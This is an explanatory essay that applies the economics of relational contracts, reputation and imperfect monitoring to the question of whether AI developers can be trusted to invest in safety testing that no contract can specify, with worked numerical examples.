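# Can reputation and repeated dealings keep AI developers investing in safety that no contract can specify?

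## Why can safety work not simply be written into a contract?

A relational contract is an agreement that no court enforces but both sides keep because each values the future relationship. Economists developed the idea to explain how firms get suppliers and employees to provide things that nobody can describe precisely in advance, such as initiative or care. The same problem arises with companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of what makes their products safe is internal work, such as looking for dangerous behaviour before a release, following up odd results and studying how to control more capable models. Customers and the public depend on this work but mostly cannot observe it. Whether reputation and repeated dealings can replace an enforceable contract depends first on why such a contract is so hard to write.

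### What a customer can put in writing

An insurance company that buys access to a model to answer policyholders' questions may want the developer to have tested it thoroughly, but standard terms offer little assurance of this. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides the service "as is", and the customer must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose. For most claims, neither side can recover lost profits or other indirect losses, and damages cannot exceed the previous twelve months' fees. None of the clauses on service, warranty or liability requires Anthropic to test a model in any particular way. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement warranted that the services would match their documentation, but otherwise also provided them "as is".

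An insurer with some bargaining power could ask for more, and some of those terms are easy to draft. The simplest is uptime, which OpenAI guarantees at 99.9% for customers who reserve capacity in advance, allowing about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. Some large customers may also receive credits when older models miss their speed targets, although OpenAI offers no such guarantee for its GPT-6 Astra model in Fast mode. The insurer could also require the developer to run a specific published safety test on the exact model version the insurer is buying and to report the results by a set date. In a dispute, an arbitrator could check the server logs and the dated test report.

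None of this captures how thorough the testing is. Two testers can each spend a week on the same model. One tries only the obvious questions, while the other notices a strange answer early on and spends the rest of the week looking for its cause. If neither finds a fault, their reports may look identical. Requiring "diligent" testing doesn't solve the problem, because an arbitrator would then have to reconstruct what a competent tester should have found suspicious at the time.

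A developer that promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research could keep the promise by relabelling other work. Although computing power can be measured, the developer decides which jobs count as safety research, and plenty of work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, serves both safety and sales.

### Seeing is not proving

Economists call something observable if the other party can see it, and verifiable if a court or arbitrator could establish it. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) gives the example of a security guard asleep on the job. The employer sees the guard sleeping, but without third-party verification cannot make a legally enforceable payment depend on it. Sometimes even the other party cannot see the effort. In the model in *Relational Contracts and the Theory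 of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001), only the supplier knows what the supplier did, while both parties see how good the product is but neither can prove it to a court.

AI safety has both problems. Testing is hidden safety effort, because people outside the developer cannot directly see how much was done or how well. The model's conduct is easier to see. After six months the insurer's staff may be quite sure that the model gives evasive answers in awkward cases. It is much harder to prove that this breaks a promise and that careless testing, rather than the limits of current methods, caused it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the cap on damages for gross negligence, but that helps only a customer who can prove what happened inside the company.

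Some security work can be written into a contract once an outsider has inspected it. OpenAI has had an independent auditor examine its security controls, and it promises customers a copy of the latest report once a year on request. Customers can then read about part of the work they could not otherwise see, and a contract can refer to it. The insurer still depends on what the auditor chose to examine.

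A contract also can't cover what nobody thought to write down. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, argues that all actual contracts are incomplete, meaning that they leave some circumstances or actions unaddressed. Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities, and the parties cannot specify them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to dig but more to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Whoever owns the mine decides what the contract left open, a power that Hart calls the residual control right.

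An AI developer holds that power over its own laboratory. A contract signed in January may list tests for leaks of personal data. If a new version of the model shows a fault in June that nobody had a name for in January, the developer decides whether to pursue it. Hart's power plant can protect itself by buying the mine, but an insurance company is not going to buy the AI developer.

Even a very long contract can leave important gaps. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had such gaps, which the two sides covered informally. Sometimes the work that a contract cannot specify is the main purpose of the job. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes how Toyota asks its line workers to be active problem solvers but cannot define beforehand which problems they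 will find or how they should solve them. The same is largely true of a good safety tester's job.

(The same theory has a second use in this field. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats the instructions that a designer gives to an AI agent as an incomplete contract. Here the party with the incomplete contract is the company that makes the model.)

### Why paying for the measurable part can backfire

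The insurer might instead pay a bonus for what it can measure, such as a high score on the named test. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed when such a bonus does harm. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and clear expression to drill the skills on the exam.

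In the relevant version of their model, a worker divides time between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. How burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Pay equals αx + β, where x is a noisy measure of the first task, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. If α is above zero, only time on the measured task raises pay, so t₂ drops to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to the buyer without some of the unmeasured task, so any bonus makes it worthless. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the buyer asks. A flat fee is therefore best, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

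They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, but a homeowner cannot measure attention to detail, and a deadline bonus would encourage the contractor to take less care. The insurer is in the homeowner's position. If it penalises late delivery, every extra day of testing costs the developer money, and the developer is still paid nothing for the testing.

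The result is stark because the assumptions are. The two tasks compete hour for hour, and the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the best bonus rate:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the buyer, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how more work on one task changes the marginal cost of the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero. The bonus should grow if work on one task makes the other easier, because C₁₂ is then negative.

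Requiring a specific safety test could plausibly make open-ended exploration either easier or harder. The equipment a developer builds to run the test may also help with exploration. In the last weeks before a release, though, the two probably compete for the same few people. So naming a test in a contract may do some good, but tying a lot of money to it is risky.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is indirect. In the electronic components industry, for example, firms tended to employ their own sales staff where they found individual sales hard to measure. This fits the theory but doesn't show how much a poorly designed bonus reduces quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first cannot draw the second away from their work. A developer can divide its testers this way, but its customers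 still cannot see how hard the second group is looking for problems.

### How businesses manage without the contract

Firms often left such gaps in their contracts long before AI. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all of which had plants in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers usually agreed on the goods and the price but were casual about other terms. A buyer would send an order with its own terms printed on the back, the seller would reply on a form with conflicting terms, and both would go ahead without resolving the conflict. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents he interviewed said that this happened frequently. One packaging maker checked its orders for a few days in each of four years and found that 60 to 75% had no agreed terms, or no binding contract at all.

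The businesses Macaulay studied also rarely relied on contract law to settle disputes. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," one purchasing agent said. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected to be free to cancel an order if they covered the seller's major expenses, although the law would have let the seller claim lost profit as well. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been in a contract case that went through trial.

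People kept their word mostly because they wanted the next order. Dissatisfied buyers went elsewhere and talked about it at trade association meetings and country clubs, and some sent suppliers report cards that reached top management. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, takes these findings as the starting point for the economic theory. In that theory, a promise holds only while the future business is worth more than the saving from breaking it.

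Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned of sampling bias, since 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food, textiles, petroleum products or scientific instruments. A more serious limit for AI is that buyers could test most of these firms' products to see whether they had received what they ordered, which Macaulay gave as one reason the firms could do without detailed contracts. The insurer cannot test the developer's diligence in this way. Macaulay also found that firms turn back to careful contracts when a failure could do great damage, whether to protect the buyer or the seller. An airline would want firm obligations from an aircraft maker, while a maker of air conditioners would want a clause protecting it from liability for a motel's lost summer trade. The "as is" terms of AI developers look like the second kind of clause, since they protect the seller.

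### Who can walk away from a developer

A developer deals again and again with several groups, and each has something it can withhold.

| Party | What it can see | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The model's behaviour in their own use; published test results | Future orders |
| Consumers | Everyday answers; news of failures | Subscriptions and use |
| Staff | Much of the safety work itself, including tests cut short | Their labour |
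| Investors | Accounts, and what managers choose to tell them | New capital |
| Cloud suppliers | How much computing power the developer uses, less often for what | Computing capacity |
| Governments | Whatever the law or the developer lets them inspect | Public contracts; permission to sell |
| Rival developers | Published research; released models, which they can test | Cooperation, and their own restraint |

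How easily a party can leave depends partly on the formal contract. A customer on Anthropic's standard terms may stop at any time by giving notice, whereas an OpenAI customer that has committed to a minimum spend generally owes that amount even if it leaves. Cloud suppliers have unusually direct leverage over developers, because Anthropic reserves the right to suspend its own customers if a vendor cuts off something the service needs.

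The table includes rivals, even though they buy nothing, because they can affect a developer's safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) argues that competition can push each developer to rush, and that a developer is more likely to take precautions if it trusts the others to do the same. It suggests that companies could help build that trust by being more open about the resources they put into safety. It also notes that regulators know far less about the technology than developers do.

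Staff see by far the most. The customers and investors who supply the money see mainly results and whatever the company publishes, including its safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. The table has no row for people who suffer third-party harm, meaning harm from a company they don't buy from, work for or invest in, and these people have no orders to cancel.

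## When does an unwritten promise enforce itself?

An AI developer's promise is self-enforcing if the developer would lose more from customers, staff and others leaving than it would save by neglecting safety. According to Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (2021), game theorists worked out the core of this argument in the late 1950s. Economists began applying it to firms and their customers around 1980.

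### Weighing the future against the saving

Gibbons and Henderson explain the idea with a game used by the economist David Kreps. A customer decides whether to trust a supplier, and both get nothing if the customer doesn't. If the customer does, the supplier can honour its promise, which gives each side 1, or betray it, which gives the supplier 2 and the customer −1. If they meet only once, the supplier will betray, and a customer who foresees this will not trust. If they keep meeting, the customer can trust the supplier until the first betrayal and never again, so a supplier that betrays would lose its gains from later meetings.

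Customers pay more to a developer they trust to test its models carefully. After paying for the safety work, the developer earns a trust premium of R a year over what it would earn without their trust. Its temptation to neglect the work for a year is c, the amount it would save. We assume for now that customers always find out by the end of the year and never pay the premium again. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of profit received next year.

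A developer that keeps its promise earns R every year, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A developer that neglects safety earns R + c this year and nothing extra after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good if R / (1 − d) ≥ R + c, or

c ≤ dR / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the reputational stake, the present value of all the premiums from next year on.

For a base case, let R = 10, c = 20 and d = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and their units do not matter because the answer depends only on d and the ratio of c to R. Honesty is worth 10 / 0.1 = 100, and neglect is worth 10 + 20 = 30. The stake is 90, which exceeds the temptation of 20, so the promise holds. The developer also gains nothing by planning to cheat later, since it will face the same comparison next year.

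The stake shrinks quickly as the developer becomes less patient:

| Discount factor | Equivalent yearly interest rate | Reputational stake | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 190 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 90 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 25% | 40 | Yes |
| 0.667 | 50% | 20 | Only just |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 15 | No |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10 | No |

The promise fails once d falls below c / (c + R), which here is two thirds. Gibbons and Henderson write the same condition in terms of the interest rate r. Cooperation lasts if r < (C − P) / (D − C), where C, D and P are the supplier's yearly payoffs from cooperating, defecting and being punished. With C = 10, D = 30 and P = 0, r must be below 50%.

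The discount factor, d, can be low even when managers are patient, because it also reflects the chance that the relationship will end anyway. At an interest rate of 5%, a 5.5% yearly chance that the business disappears lowers d to 0.9. The promise would fail if that chance rose above 30%.

A developer too impatient to keep the full promise may still keep a smaller one. Suppose a lighter testing programme earns a premium of 6, and neglecting it would save the developer only 8. The threshold for d is then 8/14, or about 0.57. A developer with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore keep the lighter promise but break the full one.

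### Why the price has to exceed the cost

So far we have taken the premium as given, but in a textbook competitive market rivals would undercut one another until the price only just covered the cost. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a firm selling at that price always cheats, because it makes no profit on honest sales and loses nothing when they stop. This is true even though they assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period. Customers foresee the cheating and pay only for the lowest quality that they can check before buying, so nobody makes the better product.

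A firm will therefore maintain good quality only if its price is far enough above cost that the future profits outweigh the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler call the extra "protection money" that customers pay the firm. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

These profits should attract newcomers, but newcomers can't win customers by charging less. Customers who know what good quality costs will take a low price as a sign that the firm intends to cheat. Firms compete by spending on things that would be worthless if their customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. This spending eventually uses up the excess profit, but each firm still has future income to lose. The spending works like collateral, but it counts only to the extent that the firm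 couldn't recover the money by selling its assets. By this reasoning, an AI developer's chips are weaker security for its promises than its name, because another company would buy the chips.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the premium has to be. If k is the cost of the good product, k₀ the cost of the worst product that firms may sell and r the interest rate per period, then

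price = k + r(k − k₀)

If the price were any lower, an established firm would earn more by cutting its quality, keeping the savings and leaving the market, which Shapiro calls a "fly-by-night" strategy. New firms would enter if the price were any higher. A new firm has to sell its first good product at the price of a bad one because buyers don't trust it yet, and the premiums it earns later exactly repay that loss.

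In the base case the difference in cost is 20 and the interest rate is about 11%, so a premium of roughly 2.2 a year would be enough, and the developer earns 10. In Shapiro's market, new firms would compete that premium down to 2.2. The developer would then lose as much in future profit from neglect as it saved, and would be indifferent between honesty and neglect. The wide margin in the base case therefore depends on something keeping new firms out, such as the expense of training a leading model.

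Klein and Leffler note that a firm whose sales are growing needs a smaller premium, because it has more to lose later. If the developer's premium grew by 5% a year, its stake would be about 172 instead of 90. Shapiro found that a minimum quality standard also reduces the premium needed, since it limits how far a firm can cut quality. If the law enforced 8 of the 20 that the developer spends on safety, the temptation would fall to 12 and the necessary premium to 1.3. But according to the published version of his paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), even the best standard generally keeps some products off the market that some customers would have liked to buy.

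### Sharing the gains

Klein and Leffler's seller has to earn the premium itself, but MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, found that this is not necessary. They studied a firm and a worker whose performance is observable but not verifiable. An agreement between the two can hold if continuing it is worth enough to them together. They can divide that surplus in any way, although the form of the agreement depends on the division.

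A voluntary bonus makes this possible. Suppose a large customer promises the developer a bonus b after each year of careful work, and each side ends the relationship if the other breaks its word. Malcomson gives two conditions for both sides to keep their promises. The developer must stand to lose at least c − b in future gains, because it also loses the bonus if it neglects the work, and the customer must stand to lose at least b. Adding the two conditions cancels b, so their joint future gain must be at least c.

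Suppose the relationship is worth 10 a year, of which the developer gets 1 after all payments and the customer gets 9. The developer's future share is worth only 9 in total, too little to stop it from neglecting safety to save 20. A bonus of 15 solves the problem. If the developer neglects safety, it still saves 20 but loses the bonus and a future worth 9, or 24 altogether. If the customer refuses to pay for good work, it saves 15 but loses a future worth 81, so both keep their word. If the developer received most of the surplus, it would need no bonus, just as a worker on an unusually high wage may work hard to keep the job.

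The bonus works only if the customer can see the safety work well enough to judge it, and few customers can. The joint surplus also includes only the two parties' own gains and losses, not harm to others. If a precaution cost 100 a year and spared strangers 1,000 in harm, neither party would enforce it to preserve a relationship worth 90.

The payments that the parties can credibly promise each other also have a ceiling. In the example, the customer cannot credibly promise a bonus above 81, because it would rather lose the developer than pay it. Even a customer that kept the whole surplus could promise no more than 90. Levin (2003), in an article also titled *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that under such a ceiling, when effort is hidden and results depend partly on luck, the best contract has only two levels of pay, one for good results and one for bad.

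Levin also showed that the best contract can often repeat the same terms every period. Instead of rewarding a good year with better terms later, the customer can just as well pay the value of that reward immediately and begin the next year on the old terms, which already give the two sides the largest joint gain. A model with the same R and c each year is therefore less crude than it looks.

Constant terms are not always best, though. Fahn and colleagues describe a model by Li and Matouschek in which only the firm knows when cash is expensive. While cash stays expensive, the worker's effort gradually falls and the promised bonus rises, until the firm can pay and the two start afresh.

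### Distrust can also last

Suppose customers expect the developer to neglect safety and refuse to pay the premium whatever it does. Careful testing would cost the developer 20 a year and earn it nothing, so it doesn't test carefully, and the customers turn out to be right. This outcome is as stable as one in which customers trust the developer. Even a patient developer, with a discount factor of 0.99, would behave the same way. A promise can therefore hold when c ≤ dR / (1 − d), but meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that it will.

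MacLeod and Malcomson found the same thing in a whole labour market. Workers can stay unemployed while jobs go unfilled, even though both sides would gain from a match, because neither believes the other would keep an unwritten agreement. Outcomes in between are also possible, such as a modest premium for a modest amount of testing. Economists who study relational contracts usually assume the parties reach the best agreement available to them. Fahn and colleagues point out that some classic papers call this natural without discussing how the parties get there. Social norms may help by giving everyone the same idea of what a decent partner does.

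Customers might not keep up the punishment, because once they have abandoned a developer, both sides would gain by starting again. A developer that expects this has less to fear. In the base case, a developer forgiven after two years would lose premiums worth only 17.1, less than the 20 it saved by breaking its promise. If it were forgiven after three years, it would lose 24.4, so customers must stay away for at least that long to deter it.

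Levin's work suggests a more believable punishment. Customers could keep buying careful work rather than leave, but on terms that give the developer no more than it could earn elsewhere. The relationship would still produce its full value, so the two sides could not both gain by cancelling the punishment. Customers would then have a large stake in the relationship, which would make their promise of a bonus credible. This seems plausible for one large customer and one developer, but thousands of subscribers would find it much harder to organise.

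### Reputation as fear and reputation as character

In everything above, customers know that the developer will neglect safety whenever neglect is profitable, and they trust it because they can see that neglect isn't profitable. But people often use "reputation" to mean a company's character. Customers may not know whether a developer would test carefully whatever the cost or would stop as soon as it had the opportunity, and they learn from what it does.

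Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even a little uncertainty of this kind can give a firm a reason to build a reputation. They took a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain of shops faces a possible competitor in one town after another. In the last town the chain gains nothing from a costly price war, because there are no later competitors to deter. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the second-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, so that later competitors will think it is the kind that prefers to fight.

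A known end date also undermines promises of quality. Klein and Leffler point out that if customers know the last year in which a firm will produce, no premium can secure good quality in that year, nor in the year before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end date avoids this problem, and some doubt about the firm's character can avoid it for most of the relationship. Fahn and colleagues cite similar work on the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which players who are unsure about each other cooperate early and stop close to the end.

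A reputation for character can also overcome mutual distrust. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees everything that happened before. If the opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to, then a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit to that strategy.

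The base case shows why patience matters so much. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the developer is committed to careful testing. Each year they pay the premium only if they think careful testing is more likely than not, and they see afterwards whether it tested carefully. If they withhold the premium and the developer tests carefully anyway, the probability they assign to its being committed at least doubles, because they had thought careful testing at most 50% likely. Six doublings raise 1% to 64%, so a developer that keeps testing carefully faces at most six years of distrust. Each of those years costs it 20, because it pays for the testing without earning the premium.

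At a discount factor of 0.95, six such years followed by permanent trust are worth about 41 to the developer. At 0.9 they are worth about −41, and the developer would do better never to begin. This is the worst case, and customers might start to trust the developer sooner. Still, a developer may be patient enough to keep an existing reputation but not to earn one from sceptical customers.

Fudenberg and Levine's result also needs changing when the players move in turn. In Kreps's trust game, a customer who refuses to trust never learns what the supplier would have done. A developer in the supplier's position cannot prove itself unless it can first sell something to people who do not trust it, as Shapiro's newcomers do.

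Whether customers trust a developer's incentives or its character matters after a failure or a change of leadership. If they rely only on its incentives, a new chief executive should hardly worry them as long as the premium and the temptation to skimp on safety stay the same. Customers who trusted the character of the old management would have to learn whether they could trust the new one. They would also find it harder to forgive a proven lapse, because they would conclude that the company was never as committed as they had thought.

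### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

All these models assume that both sides can recognize a broken promise. Gibbons and Henderson say this assumption may be "heroic," especially at the start of a relationship. They distinguish a promise's credibility (whether others believe it) from its clarity (whether others understand it). The economist Oliver Williamson, in a conversation that Gibbons recalls in an essay, described relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them." The drug company Merck, for example, asked its researchers to behave almost like academics, and working out what that meant took many years.

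The parties also have to understand how each of them could break the agreement or punish the other, and what each would gain by it. Otherwise, someone who sees unexpected behaviour cannot tell a misunderstanding from an attempt to cheat. Suppose a developer has promised thorough testing before every release and then cuts the testing from four weeks to one, because automated tools now do most of the testing. It may sincerely believe it has kept its promise, while a customer who was counting the weeks may disagree. If customers punish the change, an honest developer loses a stake of 90 over a misunderstanding, but if they let it pass, a dishonest developer can use the same excuse next time.

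*Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in a laboratory. Participants traded repeatedly in fixed buyer-seller pairs, knowing that the game would change after a few periods but not how. Before trading, each pair could write a non-binding agreement. Some wrote narrow rules for the game they knew, and others wrote broader principles that could apply to a new one. Just before the change, the experimenters described several possible new games and asked participants what their agreement required in each and what they expected to happen.

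The pairs with principles earned more after the change. They were no more likely to interpret their agreement the same way, but they were more often willing to do what it required. The pairs that earned little had often failed to reach any equilibrium, because one side's actions did not match what the other expected.

This comparison can't show that the principles caused the better results, because the pairs chose their own agreements and those who wrote principles may have been better partners anyway. Gibbons and colleagues ran a second version that nudged more pairs into writing principles. More pairs settled on the efficient quality immediately after the change, but they did not agree on a new price. Some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, the pairs fell into conflict, and in the long run they earned no more than without the nudge.

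## What if nobody outside can see the safety work?

In the base case, customers always discover neglect by the end of the year. In practice, a developer could cut back its testing for years without anyone outside noticing, because a carelessly tested model may work well for most purposes. The threat of lost trust then deters neglect only to the extent that neglect is likely to be discovered.

### The chance of being caught

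Suppose outsiders discover a year of neglect with probability q, and never accuse a careful developer by mistake. Neglect that escapes notice in its own year stays secret. As before, the developer would save 20 by neglecting safety for a year and has a reputational stake of 90. The saving is certain, but the average loss is now only 90q. The developer keeps its promise if

90q ≥ 20, or q ≥ 0.22

Neglecting safety every year until someone notices is worth 30 / (0.1 + 0.9q), which exceeds the 100 from honesty only if q is below the same 22%.

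| Yearly chance of discovery | Largest temptation the developer resists | Premium needed to resist a temptation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 45 | 4.4 |
| 22% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 44 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 222 |

In principle a larger premium can make up for poor detection, but the premium needed soon becomes implausibly large. At a 5% chance of discovery, customers would have to pay about 64 extra a year, 20 for the safety work and 44 as the premium.

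### When careful developers have accidents too

Customers rarely discover neglect directly. More often they see a possible sign of it, such as an accident, which can also happen to a careful developer. Suppose a careful developer has an accident in 1% of years and a careless one in 6%, and customers permanently stop trusting a developer after any accident.

Let V be the value of always being careful. The developer earns 10 this year and has a 99% chance of still being trusted next year, so

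V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V

V = 10 / (1 − 0.891) = 91.7

An accident this year would cost it everything from next year on, which is worth 0.9 × 91.7 = 82.6 today. Neglect raises the chance of that loss by five percentage points, from 1% to 6%, so the average cost of a year's neglect is

0.05 × 82.6 = 4.1

The developer will therefore resist a temptation of at most about 4.1, far below the 20 it could save. If a is the yearly chance of an accident for a careful developer and b the chance for a careless one, the general condition is

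c ≤ (b − a)dR / (1 − d(1 − a))

The limit falls from 90 to 4.1 almost entirely because neglect so seldom causes an accident. If careful developers never had accidents and careless ones had them in 5% of years, the limit would still be only 4.5. The accidents that careful developers do have also reduce the value of an honest business from 100 to 91.7.

More patience helps, but a developer would need a discount factor of about 0.985, equivalent to an interest rate of 1.5%, to resist a temptation of 20. Even a developer with almost unlimited patience would not resist a temptation above 50, because it will eventually have an accident however careful it is, and this limits its future premiums.

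### Why customers punish bad luck

Punishment can be necessary even when everyone believes a developer was careful, though abandoning it may then seem pointless. Green and Porter (1984) explained why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, which studies a cartel whose members agree to hold back production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price might mean that someone has secretly produced too much, or just that demand was weak.

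The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes such a price war more likely. If the trigger and the length of the price war are well chosen, the extra risk cancels out the gain and nobody cheats.

Every price war then results from weak demand, and the firms know this. They still can't ignore a low price, because cheating would become profitable if they did. No firm has to sacrifice anything to carry out the threat of a price war, because competing is its best choice while the others are competing.

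Green and Porter argue that a sudden price war may help keep a cartel going, though economists had usually read one as a sign that the cartel was failing. In their example, a cartel checks prices weekly, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel would have about one price war a year. They report that estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s were similar, but say that few industries fit their assumptions.

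The same reasoning applies to customers who leave a developer after an accident. They may all believe it was careful, but it was careful only because it expected them to leave. If the temptation is small, they don't have to leave forever. With the accident rates above, deterring a temptation of 3 takes about 12 years of distrust after each accident. By comparison, deterring a temptation of 20 took only three years when customers always discovered neglect.

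A cartel's price war gives the public cheaper goods, but a developer that keeps selling during a spell of distrust has no premium to protect, and so loses that reason to test carefully. Punishing a developer for bad luck can therefore cause the neglect that the punishment was meant to prevent.

### Why good news is a weaker discipline

Customers could also judge a developer by its successes, such as finding a serious flaw before anyone else does. Suppose a careful developer has a visible success in 6% of years and a careless one in 1%. The gap is five percentage points, as it was with accidents, but customers can only punish the lack of a success. If they withdraw their trust after any year without one, even a careful developer has a 94% chance of losing it in the first year. Being careful is worth only 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.06) = 10.6, and the largest temptation the developer would resist is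 about 0.5.

The problem gets worse if the two sides can change their behaviour every week instead of every year. In any given week, almost every developer, careful or not, will have no success, so customers learn almost nothing from the lack of one. An accident is as informative in a week as in a year, because a careless developer is still about six times as likely to have one.

When players act frequently, only distinct pieces of bad news can sustain cooperation, a finding that Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), in *Reputation for Quality*, credit partly to Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce. Good news, or a measure that fluctuates continuously, is so noisy that any punishment strong enough to deter cheating would destroy all the gains from cooperation. A customer satisfaction score is one such measure, since it moves a little every day for many reasons.

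Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, also found that faster information can make cooperation harder. If partners see each other's actions perfectly, getting reports sooner has the same effect as a lower interest rate, and both help cooperation. If they see only imperfect signals, a lower interest rate still helps, but faster reports hurt when the interest rate is already low. Roughly, partners who review a whole year at once can use a single threat to discourage neglect in every month, while partners who react to each month's news will more often punish each other for bad luck.

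### When quality takes years to build

In the calculations so far, the risk of an accident depends only on what the developer does this year, but the benefits of much safety work last longer. A developer that has spent years building good tests and hiring people who know how to use them could probably stop investing for a while before its models became noticeably less safe.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn therefore treat quality as a stock built by past investment. A firm's product has either high or low quality. At random moments, on average λ times a year, the existing quality becomes obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines how likely the new quality is to be high. Customers see neither the quality nor the investment. They pay a price equal to the firm's reputation, x, which is the probability they assign to high quality.

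The firm invests when

λΔ(x) > the yearly cost of investing

where Δ(x) is how much more the firm is worth with high quality than with low quality when its reputation is x. What it does therefore depends on how Δ changes with reputation, and this depends on the kind of news customers receive.

Suppose only low-quality products break down, so that a single breakdown proves low quality and reduces the firm's reputation to zero. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this perfect bad news. High quality protects a firm from breakdowns, and this protection is worth more to a firm with more to lose, so a firm invests only when its reputation is high. If customers expect a firm with a low reputation not to invest, they may lower their opinion of it further. After a breakdown, customers assume that the firm has stopped investing and will pay nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to invest and never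 recovers.

The dividing line between the two groups depends partly on what customers expect. Over a range of reputations, a firm will invest if customers think it will and give up if they think it won't. Two developers with the same technology and costs could therefore end up at opposite extremes.

Even a firm with a perfect reputation invests only if

[λ / (r + λ + μ)] × μ(1 − s) / r > s

Here r is the interest rate, μ is the average number of breakdowns per year for a low-quality product, and s is the cost of investing as a share of the firm's revenue. If the interest rate is 11% and quality becomes obsolete every two years on average, the firm will spend up to about 26% of its revenue on quality when a low-quality product breaks down once in 20 years, and up to about 7% when it breaks down once in 100 years.

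With perfect good news, the pattern reverses. A breakthrough proves high quality and raises the firm's reputation to the maximum. This gain is worth most to a firm with a low reputation, so such a firm invests until it has a breakthrough, then stops and lets its reputation fall before investing again.

Most accidents with AI models don't prove that the developer neglected safety, since careful developers have them too. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when no signal is conclusive, firms with the very best reputations tend to neglect quality, because customers are so sure of them that one more signal hardly changes anyone's mind. If investment is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with low reputations invest in quality and only those near the top neglect it. So a leading developer's reputation protects the public best when a failure would prove neglect, as leaked records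 of skipped tests might.

More information about quality does not always encourage investment. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that if customers learn from breakdowns that prove quality is low, adding frequent good news that proves quality is high can end investment when quality becomes obsolete quickly. A firm that has failed can then recover its reputation, so it has less reason to avoid failure.

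Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay has been cited as evidence that firms give up after bad news. Sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This fits the theory, but buyers may also have been quicker to complain about a seller whom others had already criticised.

### Reputations for character wear out

Fudenberg and Levine showed that a patient firm can gain a great deal if customers think it may be committed to careful work. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, found that this kind of reputation cannot last if customers see only noisy signals and the firm is imitating a committed one.

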